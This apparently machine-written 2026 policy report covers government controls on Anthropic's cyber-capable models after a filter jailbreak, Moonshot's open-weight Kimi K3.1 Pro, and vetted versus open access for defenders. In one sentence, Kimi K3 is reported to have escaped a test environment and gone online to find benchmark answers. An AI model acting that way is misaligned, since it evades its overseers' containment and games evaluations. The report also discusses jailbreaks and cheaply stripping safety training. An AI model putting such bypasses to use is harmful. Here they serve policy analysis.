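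The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

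If Anthropic is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable was withdrawn. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government did not offer a detailed account of its own. The government had not disclosed the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

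The legal basis was also new. Under the letter, one company needed a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds for this requirement. One is a 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

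The firm's lawyers doubted that either ground extended that far. The department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and Congress was considering a bill to cover it. The lawyers also knew of no precedent for applying a rule about particular countries to every foreign person. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, although the government's later retreat may have left the court little to decide.

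Approved users lost access to Mythos 5 even though they already worked without the filters that Amazon's researchers had bypassed on the public model, so the bypass gave them nothing new. According to GovCon Wire, which cited the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, parts of the NSA also lost access, about a week after Trump had ordered that no company be able to switch off such systems. Some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, which the government had not mentioned.

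### The return of Anthropic's models and the launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that officials were wary of wide release even with Anthropic's extra filters. For a few days, government-approved organisations could use the less restricted model while the public couldn't use the heavily filtered one.

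OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day. It had planned to open the model to everyone. The White House's cyber and science offices had asked it to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source described the request as a matter of security, and Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

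Accounts differ on how much control the US government had over which companies got access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had approved the participation of around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Sharing a list would give officials much less control than requiring their approval for each company. It is unclear from either account whether officials rejected any companies.

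OpenAI complied but repeated its April objection to central gatekeeping. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It called the limited launch the strongest path to wider availability.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

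| Period | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | A small group of Glasswing partners | Everyone | Not yet launched |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers | Not yet launched |
| June 26–30 | Some US organisations | No customers | About 20 companies |
| From July 1 | Some US organisations, with more to follow after talks with the government | Everyone | A limited group until officials cleared a broad launch, which Axios reported on July 8 |

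Anthropic made concessions to reach this outcome. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. It promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also agreed to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to share its threat reports with them before publication.

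To avoid a repeat, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it takes the user further beyond what existing tools allow, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier to find. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score near the bottom on the first measure. Officials could use the published scale to decide when to act, but they are not obliged to.

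### What this means for approved users

Being on a company's list of trusted users no longer guarantees access to its model. Before June, a defender who wanted Mythos had to persuade Anthropic. The government can now also cut off everyone on Anthropic's list, as it did on June 12, and then restore access for some of them. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when the remaining Glasswing members could have Mythos 5.

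The government's role affects applicants most in Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier, because the company reviews those applications with the government. Anthropic's public rules don't appear to cover what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. If an electricity company's red team waits three months, it can't tell whether Anthropic or an agency is causing the delay, so it doesn't know whom to contact or what evidence would help.

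Much of the framework that Trump's order required is also secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. Some secrecy makes sense because a public list of hacking tests would help developers tune their models to pass them. But a contributor to Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a rough threshold for computing power or capability, so developers would know whether their models face review. Defenders planning around the next model would also know whether to expect a delay.

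### Licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare on October 13, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which published his full argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now sets the standards that models must meet, influences who gets them early and clears them for public release. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do.

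Some people on the right agree. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's earlier prediction that voluntary testing would become mandatory pre-approval.

The White House maintains that the order did not create a licensing system, and that may well be true. Section 3, on frontier models, ends with a clause under which nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of new models. But the clause covers only that section, and the Commerce Department acted under export-control law. Its June 12 letter, sent ten days after the order, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign person.

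GPT-5.6 is a harder case. OpenAI could presumably have refused the request, but nobody knows what would have happened if it had. The Center for American Progress thinks the company had taken note of how Anthropic was treated two weeks earlier, which is plausible but can't be proved from the public record. To a company about to launch a model, such a request probably feels much like a licence condition. The difference matters more afterwards, because a licensing law would normally come with published criteria and a right of appeal, and OpenAI's would-be customers had neither.

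Secret rules also leave room for favouritism. Conner imagines officials treating the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. The Defense Department was already in court with Anthropic over an attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, so it is fair to ask whether the June letter was retaliation. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and allow courts to review such decisions. Anthropic similarly supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

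### Defenders outside the United States

The Commerce letter applied to every foreign body that used Mythos 5. Press reports had named NATO and the EU's ENISA among those admitted to Glasswing. Techzine reported that ENISA had been invited to Glasswing but was not among the members that kept the older Mythos Preview. It is unclear whether the agency ever used the model.

The June 26 exemption reopened Mythos 5 to US organisations. A Canadian engineer at an American electricity company on the approved list could use the model again, but the same engineer at an Ontario utility could not, even if the two companies ran connected grids and an attack on one could cause blackouts in both. Foreign defenders still benefit when American companies fix products used worldwide, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but they get no such help with software that only their own country uses, such as a national tax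 system.

The letter's terms would also have covered Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's filters before launch. In October, Conner's list of open questions still included whether the August framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US government could cut off access for one of the few outside bodies able to check American developers' safety claims.

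*Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 draft by Woodward and Rogoyski from the University of Surrey, argues that countries without a leading AI developer should treat access to advanced AI as something they can lose at any time. It compares this access to satellite navigation. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been a US ally for decades. Most countries can't do the same for AI because training a leading model costs too much and the cost rises every year.

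They recommend fallback capacity instead. A critical organisation should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. It should store the weights itself and have enough hardware to run them, because a government can close a hosting site as easily as an API. It should also practise switching over. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

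They admit that this fallback provides a minimum and does not match the best closed models. June was also a mild test, since Anthropic's other models still worked and a defender in Paris could switch to Opus 4.8 without any national plan. The fallback is meant for a letter covering all of a company's models, which would do far more damage.

Their other remedy is for allied governments to seek, through diplomacy, published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for their own defenders. The United States should keep access open for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when it restricts everyone else. Vetting would make this much easier. In June, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, but a developer that already knows which accounts belong to allied defenders can exempt them the same day.

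Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works, in reply to the objection that June was an aberration because access came back within weeks. They acknowledge that they are generalising from a single episode, but GPT-5.6's launch lends their view some support, since it also kept most foreign defenders waiting.

### The case for a larger state role

Governments know things about attackers that companies don't. Anthropic can confirm that a penetration tester's employer exists, but an intelligence agency may know that it is a front for a foreign spy service. The June memorandum directed agencies to develop partnerships with AI companies within 120 days, which could include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet personnel. If agencies extended that help to vetting applicants for the most dangerous tiers, developers would have some evidence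 of applicants' intent, which their own checks can't establish.

The second argument for government involvement is that it can reach the organisations least likely to join a company's programme on their own. Trump's order directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defence agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

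The order also created a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. Anthropic has agreed to take part. Its list of flaws contains many duplicates, so a shared register could save reviewers and maintainers a lot of work. A hospital would receive a patch without using the model, which amounts to output-only access run by the government.

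The government's record so far weakens both arguments. In April, CISA, the agency with the widest reach, had no access to Mythos Preview while some other agencies were already using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and hired no experts, and called its approvals "almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reported. Khan is a critic, but his description fits a letter that gave no details and went through no interagency review.

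A state scheme would also make refusals harder to challenge. A testing firm that Anthropic rejects for lack of certified staff can hire some and apply again. If an intelligence agency objects to a firm on classified grounds, the firm may never learn the reason, and a mistaken name match could exclude it permanently. To use classified evidence fairly, the government would need an independent reviewer with the clearance to read it and the power to overrule the agency.

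## Open-weight models as the alternative

A government letter cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a month later was still the highest-scoring open-weight model. Defenders can download it without anyone's approval, but so can attackers. Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to attackers by removing cyberattack material from its training. It also published a measurement of how much this helped, which few developers have done.

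### What removing the hacking data achieved

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on October 23 and put the weights on Hugging Face twelve days later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, released in July, with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer largely rewards a model for completing tasks. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among those it rewarded. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

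Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the model's choice. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. Moonshot's scores for two other open models were 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

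The cuts doubled the model's failure rate but reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. If Moonshot's figures are right, an attacker is far better equipped with K3.1 Pro than with K3, and slightly better equipped still with V4.1-Flash.

The cuts probably did so little because exploiting a flaw takes a lot of ordinary programming knowledge. A model that can repair a memory error understands what goes wrong when the error occurs. Moonshot could hardly remove that understanding without making the model worse at programming, a large part of what its customers want. The cuts also came late, since K3.1 Pro started from K3, which had presumably already learned from public writing on security. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that never saw such material. Filtering may work better in biology. The developers of Evo 2 could leave out the genomes of viruses that infect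 animals and plants because those genomes are easy to identify, whereas hacking knowledge overlaps with ordinary code.

Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat its test, and the 81% figure does not mean that four out of five real attacks would succeed. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models, with safeguards off, did so on about 20 of the flaws. K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, so that test was probably much easier.

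### Why published safeguards come off

A developer's classifiers stay on its own servers, so whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to screen its inputs and outputs. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of what it knows in place, so further training can undo it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing.

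Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safeguards while adapting it for harmless work, and standard tests often missed the damage. Toh and Jain add that a developer's safety tests cover only the version it published. Other people alter the model and upload their own versions, which nobody has to test. A hospital that wants an open model should therefore download it from the original developer's page.

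Removing training data is a more lasting safeguard than training a model to refuse, because a model that never learned a skill has to be taught it, which takes suitable material and more computing. But removing data left K3.1 Pro with so much ability that few attackers would need to do this.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones using the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. An open model's lag is the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as well and the release of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

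Other estimates of the lag use different tests. The research group Epoch AI tracks it on its own general index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, tracks it on Epoch's cyber index. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
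|---|---|---|
| Raschka, November 4 | K3.1 Pro when its weights came out, general ability | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 3 | K3.1 Pro a month later | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Average for the best open models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
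| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open models trail further in hacking than in general ability. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, that could explain the gap, because Fable's filters sent hacking requests to a weaker model, and K3 would have learned little about hacking from the outputs.

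Open-weight models are not catching up as steadily as some people expected. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would close on that date. Dborin doubted the trend line because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

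Raschka's method understates vetted defenders' lead because it ignores closed models that the public can't use. Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview from April 7, two months before Fable 5 came out. By November 4 at the latest, an open model had a higher general score than Fable 5. If Fable 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the members' lead in general ability lasted seven months at most.

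### Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months

On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The six-month mark passed on December 2.

At least one closed rival was ahead of that schedule. Happe and colleagues describe GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, as comparable in capability to Mythos Preview. OpenAI has since gone well beyond that level. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards off, both models in every completed run broke into a simulated network that had no deliberately planted weakness. By comparison, The Last Ones, the test Mythos Preview was first to complete in April, simulates a small and weakly defended company.

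The open model K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's general score about five months after the forecast was made, slightly earlier than predicted. The evidence on hacking is less clear. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, apparently The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. K3.1 Pro would presumably do better than K3, because it scored much higher on Moonshot's own test.

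Barry's estimate also suggests that open models are close. If it dates from about late October, when Epoch published other tests of GLM-5.3, the model was then where the closed frontier had been in March or April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared. Open models have therefore probably come close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability near the early end of Anthropic's range. A result for K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones would settle much of the remaining doubt.

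The lag between open and closed models matters less for organisations with weak defences. A small company whose network resembles The Last Ones will be in danger once open models can reliably complete that test, however far ahead closed models are by then.

### What open weights give a defender and what they cost

A small testing firm that fails Anthropic's vetting can download the open-weight model K3.1 Pro the same day. If it runs the model on its own machines, details of its clients' unpatched flaws stay there, and no developer stores the traffic for 30 days. Nobody can cut off the firm's access in the middle of a test.

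The firm can also modify the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the programming company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent. Similarly, a maker of pump controllers could train an open model on the unusual programming language its equipment uses, without sending the code to anyone.

The biggest cost is hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of it. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly four times as much as the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face's responders used in July. The Dell version of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips as the compatible machine. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

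Running the model safely also takes skill. Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test environment and went online to find a benchmark's answers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot itself warned that K3 might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf and advised users to set explicit limits. A firm that uses such a model on a client's network has to build those limits itself, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its authorised targets.

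The firm also gets a weaker model. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index and K3.1 Pro scored 337. The gap may matter little for narrow jobs, since Happe and colleagues cite research in which much smaller models got competitive results at penetration testing. Smaller models are also far cheaper to run.

A model as large as K3.1 Pro needs so much hardware that most people will probably use it through Moonshot's own service or a hosting company. A host can check customers' identities, monitor what they do and cut them off, much as Anthropic can. This could stop many casual misusers, but hosts compete for customers, and someone refused by one host can try another or rent a bare server to run the model.

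A defender that uses an open model through a hosting company sends its data to that company, so it loses the main privacy benefit of open weights. But if one host drops the model, the defender can keep using it through another, which it can't do with Mythos.

### The arguments of July 2026

On July 16, Moonshot announced K3 and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The break-in led Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, to call for unrestricted models for all defenders. That month Mozilla also published the first edition of *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models. By the time the second edition came out in September, US policymakers had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

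In the September edition, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models and a phone model that diagnoses cassava disease for East African farmers without a signal. He wrote that "none of them asked permission". These are good reasons to keep small models open, which hardly anyone wants to restrict, but they don't show that a developer should publish a model that can write exploits for the Linux kernel.

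According to Maier, Moonshot said that open access helps teams that audit old code, which rarely gets a security review, and that hacking ability should spread gradually. Security researchers have also long published flaws and tools openly because public pressure makes vendors fix the flaws. Happe and colleagues conclude that AI hacking agents help attackers more in the short term but may eventually give more people the means to defend themselves.

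AISI warned in July that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has since added concrete evidence for that warning. It summarises an October 29 report on Firefox, whose security fixes can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

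This helps attackers much more than defenders, because the fix already exists and users are waiting for it. Mozilla could respond by shortening the wait, but volunteer projects with slower release schedules would find that harder.

The best argument against restriction is that one developer's restraint achieves little while others publish their models. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would be more useful to attackers for hacking than K3.1 Pro. Restriction therefore helps most when no equally dangerous open model exists yet, and it would require both American and Chinese developers to hold back.

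Moonshot accepts part of this argument. It says it does not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the public versions of those closed models have filters that block most exploit work. An open model that matches them gives attackers abilities the filters had kept from them, so the fairer comparison is with other open models.

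### Gated weights, tiers and delayed release

A developer could give the weights only to people it has checked, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3 for academics. This would suit AI safety researchers, but a single leak of a strong hacking model would amount to an open release, and a licence does little to prevent one. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open models, which Chinese researchers allegedly adapted for military purposes although the licence forbade it. They would let a developer publish a model only when credible evidence shows that the developer can manage its risks. They note that at present one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

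Toh and Jain propose three tiers based mainly on what a model can do. Models for learning would have limited abilities and open weights. Models for research and development might be open or limited to registered users, depending on their strength. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest models, which would not be available for public download. A model's tier would depend on its highest rating on any of four measures: its capability, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety.

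K3.1 Pro can work for long periods by itself and write exploits, so it would probably land in the top tier, which would have ruled out the November release. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to run the tiers, with an international body setting common criteria as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. But companies adopt internet protocols voluntarily because their products would otherwise fail to connect. The plan is weaker because a developer that ignores an access tier loses nothing and may gain customers.

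Delayed release needs less cooperation. A developer would let vetted defenders use a model for some months and then publish the weights. Moonshot had a much shorter delay for Kimi K3, which it announced eleven days before the weights were due. AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) within that time, so governments could warn people before the release became irreversible. But defenders got no head start, because anyone could already use K3 through Moonshot's apps and API.

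A useful delay would have to be longer, with only vetted users allowed to do hacking work in the meantime. A 90-day delay would match the usual secrecy period for a new flaw. Moonshot would then have published K3.1 Pro's weights in late January 2027. Defenders who can't pass vetting would have waited until then, while attackers could still have used V4.1-Flash.

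## Speed, reach and fairness compared

By early December 2026, defenders could get help from a strong AI model through several routes, each with its own gatekeeper. The table also includes Project Glasswing as it worked before Anthropic merged it into the Cyber Verification Program, and the partner lists that US officials influenced in June.

| Route | Who decides | What they check | Time to get in | Who misses out | Who can withdraw it | Evidence of benefit |
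|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | How many people depend on the software; the organisation's security | No published process | Individuals, most small organisations | Anthropic, US government | Members reported 129,000 verified flaws, mostly in private code |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Identity, type of work, security controls, proof of skill for the upper tiers | Two days, two weeks or no target, depending on the tier | Individuals who write exploits; new firms without credentials | Anthropic, US government | No published count |
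| Daybreak Blue and Red | OpenAI | Identity, organisation, planned work | No published target | Individuals who want Red; people in some regions | OpenAI, US government | OpenAI found flaws in Chrome and Firefox; no count for members |
| Partner products and scans | The developer and often a security firm | Mainly who owns or maintains the code | Depends on the supplier | Organisations with no source code and no supplier | The developer or supplier | Testers accepted 85 of 97 serious findings from OSS Scanner |
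| Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic, which developed it with the US government | Mostly unpublished | No published target | At first, everyone outside a set of US organisations | Anthropic, US government | Nearly half of Mythos's protein designs worked in Anthropic's own project |
| Safety evaluators such as METR | Each developer | Expertise, independence | By arrangement | Most university groups | The developer | METR revealed uncertainty that Anthropic's public risk report had left out |
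| Partner lists of June 2026 | US officials and the developer | Unpublished | Two weeks without Mythos 5, then a list | Most foreign organisations, the public | US government | None published |
| Open weights | Nobody, once they are public | Nothing | As long as the download takes | Anyone without the hardware or skill | Nobody | Hugging Face reconstructed an intrusion in hours |

Vetted access is still expanding. On November 30, Mythos 5.2 became available to verified US public sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

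The evidence column is the weakest part of the table. Finding a flaw or reading a log is a step towards safety, but it doesn't by itself prevent an attack. In one of the few published examples of prevention, from Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. One example isn't enough to determine which route protects more people, but a simple calculation can show what the answer depends on.

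### An illustrative model of exposure

Suppose an organisation's software contains flaws that a strong model could find. The organisation starts fixing them on day *s*, and attackers with an equally strong model appear on day *A*. Repairs take *T* days on average, and every day the organisation gets through the same share of whatever is left. About 37% of the flaws then remain after *T* days and about 14% after twice that. The expected exposure is the average number of days for which attackers can use a flaw before the organisation fixes it:

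- *T* · exp(−(*A* − *s*)/*T*), if the organisation starts on or before day *A*
- (*s* − *A*) + *T*, if it starts later

In the first formula, the exponential is the share of flaws still open when attackers arrive, and each of those takes another *T* days on average to repair. In the second, every flaw is open to attackers until repairs begin.

If flaws take an average of 90 days to repair and a developer publishes the weights on day 0, defenders and attackers start together, and every defender's flaws are exposed to attackers for an average of 90 days. If the developer instead gives vetted defenders access on day 0 and attackers have nothing comparable until day 180, the vetted defenders will have fixed about 86% of their flaws by then, and their average exposure falls to about 12 days.

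If the scheme admits 20% of defenders and the others start only when attackers do, those others still have 90 days of exposure. The average across all defenders is about 74 days. That is only 16 days less than under open release, because four in five defenders gain nothing from vetted access.

The excluded defenders may have to wait even longer, for instance because they fail the checks and can't afford to run an open model. Each extra day adds a day to their exposure. Once they have waited more than about 19 days after attackers appear, average exposure passes 90 days and open release does better. This break-even point is about 4 days if the scheme admits 5% of defenders and about 78 days if it admits half.

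These numbers are illustrative, but some data on repair times exist. According to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as quoted by the security company Eclypsium, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully resolve critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In this model, that corresponds to a mean of 62 days. Open-source projects look much slower. Only about a quarter of Anthropic's early reports had a known fix after roughly 90 days, which would imply a mean of about 300 days, or less if silent patches are common.

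| Mean repair time | Exposure after open release | Exposure of admitted defenders with a 180-day lead | Average if 20% get in | Extra wait that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | Under 1 day | 24 days | 7 days |
| 62 days | 62 days | 3 days | 50 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 12 days | 74 days | 19 days |
| 300 days | 300 days | 165 days | 273 days | 34 days |

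By the time attackers arrive, a fast organisation is almost safe, while a slow one is still badly exposed. But a head start spares the slow organisation 135 days of exposure. It can spare the fast one at most 30, because the fast one would have been exposed for only 30 days without it. Admitting only the most capable defenders therefore makes sense mainly if their repairs also protect other people.

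### What breaks the model

The model favours open release because it assumes that every defender can start on the day the weights come out. K3.1 Pro needs a data-centre server, and most organisations have nobody to run it. If the excluded defenders would take 60 days to get an open model working, vetted access stays ahead until their wait for it exceeds about 79 days, instead of 19. The comparison depends on how much longer these defenders wait under vetting than they would under open release.

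However, the model assumes that vetting keeps attackers out until day 180, which is towards the long end of the 4 to 7 month lag AISI estimates for cyber tasks. With a 120-day lead, the admitted defenders' exposure doubles to about 24 days. If someone steals the AI model or finds a reliable jailbreak after 60 days, their exposure rises to 46 days, and open release does better if the excluded defenders wait more than about 11 extra days. If an equally dangerous open model exists on day 0, the lead has no value.

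The assumption that repairs will continue at a steady pace is more doubtful. A strong model finds flaws faster without adding anyone to fix them, so the mean repair time may rise just when defenders need it to fall. If it doubles from 90 to 180 days, the admitted defenders' exposure rises from 12 days to 66, even with the full 180-day lead. Some flaws never get fixed, and a lead doesn't help with those. Eclypsium quotes another figure from Verizon's report, that organisations fully resolved only 26% of the known-exploited critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

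The last assumption, that each organisation fixes only its own flaws, understates the benefit of vetted access. When Microsoft repairs Windows, its customers benefit too. If the admitted 20% make software that accounts for half of all the potential harm, weighting by harm lowers the average exposure from 74 days to 51. The excluded defenders could then wait about 78 extra days before open release came out ahead. This is the best argument for how Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, but it depends on customers installing the repairs, and many don't do so quickly.

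### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call slow organizations "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software, have few security staff and take a long time to install updates. In a British government survey the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

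The paper builds on a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of how attack and defence respond to more investment. When both sides spend little, extra spending tends to help attackers, because the defender probably hasn't found the flaw that the attacker finds. When both spend a lot, extra spending helps defenders, because a system has a finite number of flaws and a determined defender can find them all. A company like Google may reach that point with AI, but Murphy and Stone argue that most organisations will not spend enough.

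Many of these organisations have so far escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and choose profitable targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change this by running attacks with little supervision, letting less skilled people take part and making attackers harder to identify. Small firms that were never worth a criminal's time could then become targets.

Two attacks from 2017 show the harm slow patching can do. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware about two months before the attack, which still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The credit agency Equifax learned in early March of a critical flaw in software it used, and patched most of its systems within days. But it missed one old web application. Attackers broke in through that application in May, and Equifax did not notice until the end of July.

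Equifax had not followed an audit's recommendations, made years earlier, to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems. A stronger model would have helped only if someone had acted on its findings.

Early access for software makers can expose their slower customers to attack sooner. Once a vendor publishes a patch, an attacker can study the change to find the flaw it fixed, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to make this much faster. GLM-5.3 has already done this with Firefox. Customers who haven't installed the patch effectively face attackers from the day it comes out, rather than from day 180. The number of patches is also growing. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced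 roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier.

Open release has the same problem and gives attackers access sooner. An organisation that takes two months to install an update will not quickly set up its own AI model. It may therefore benefit from vetted access even if it is not admitted, because attackers start later. Suppose a water utility already plans to replace its vulnerable control system, starting on day 200 and taking 90 days on average. After an open release on day 0, it is exposed for an average of 290 days. If attackers have nothing comparable until day 180, the average falls to 110 days.

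That benefit depends on the utility having such a plan. Murphy and Stone observe that trailing-edge organisations tend to increase their security spending sharply only after a successful attack. If so, the utility may make no improvements during the six months that attackers are kept away.

### Who gets to choose

Selective access also gives developers power over the security industry. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now a firm without the strongest model may lose customers to a rival that has it, whatever the quality of its staff. An open model lets both firms compete on equal terms if they can afford the hardware.

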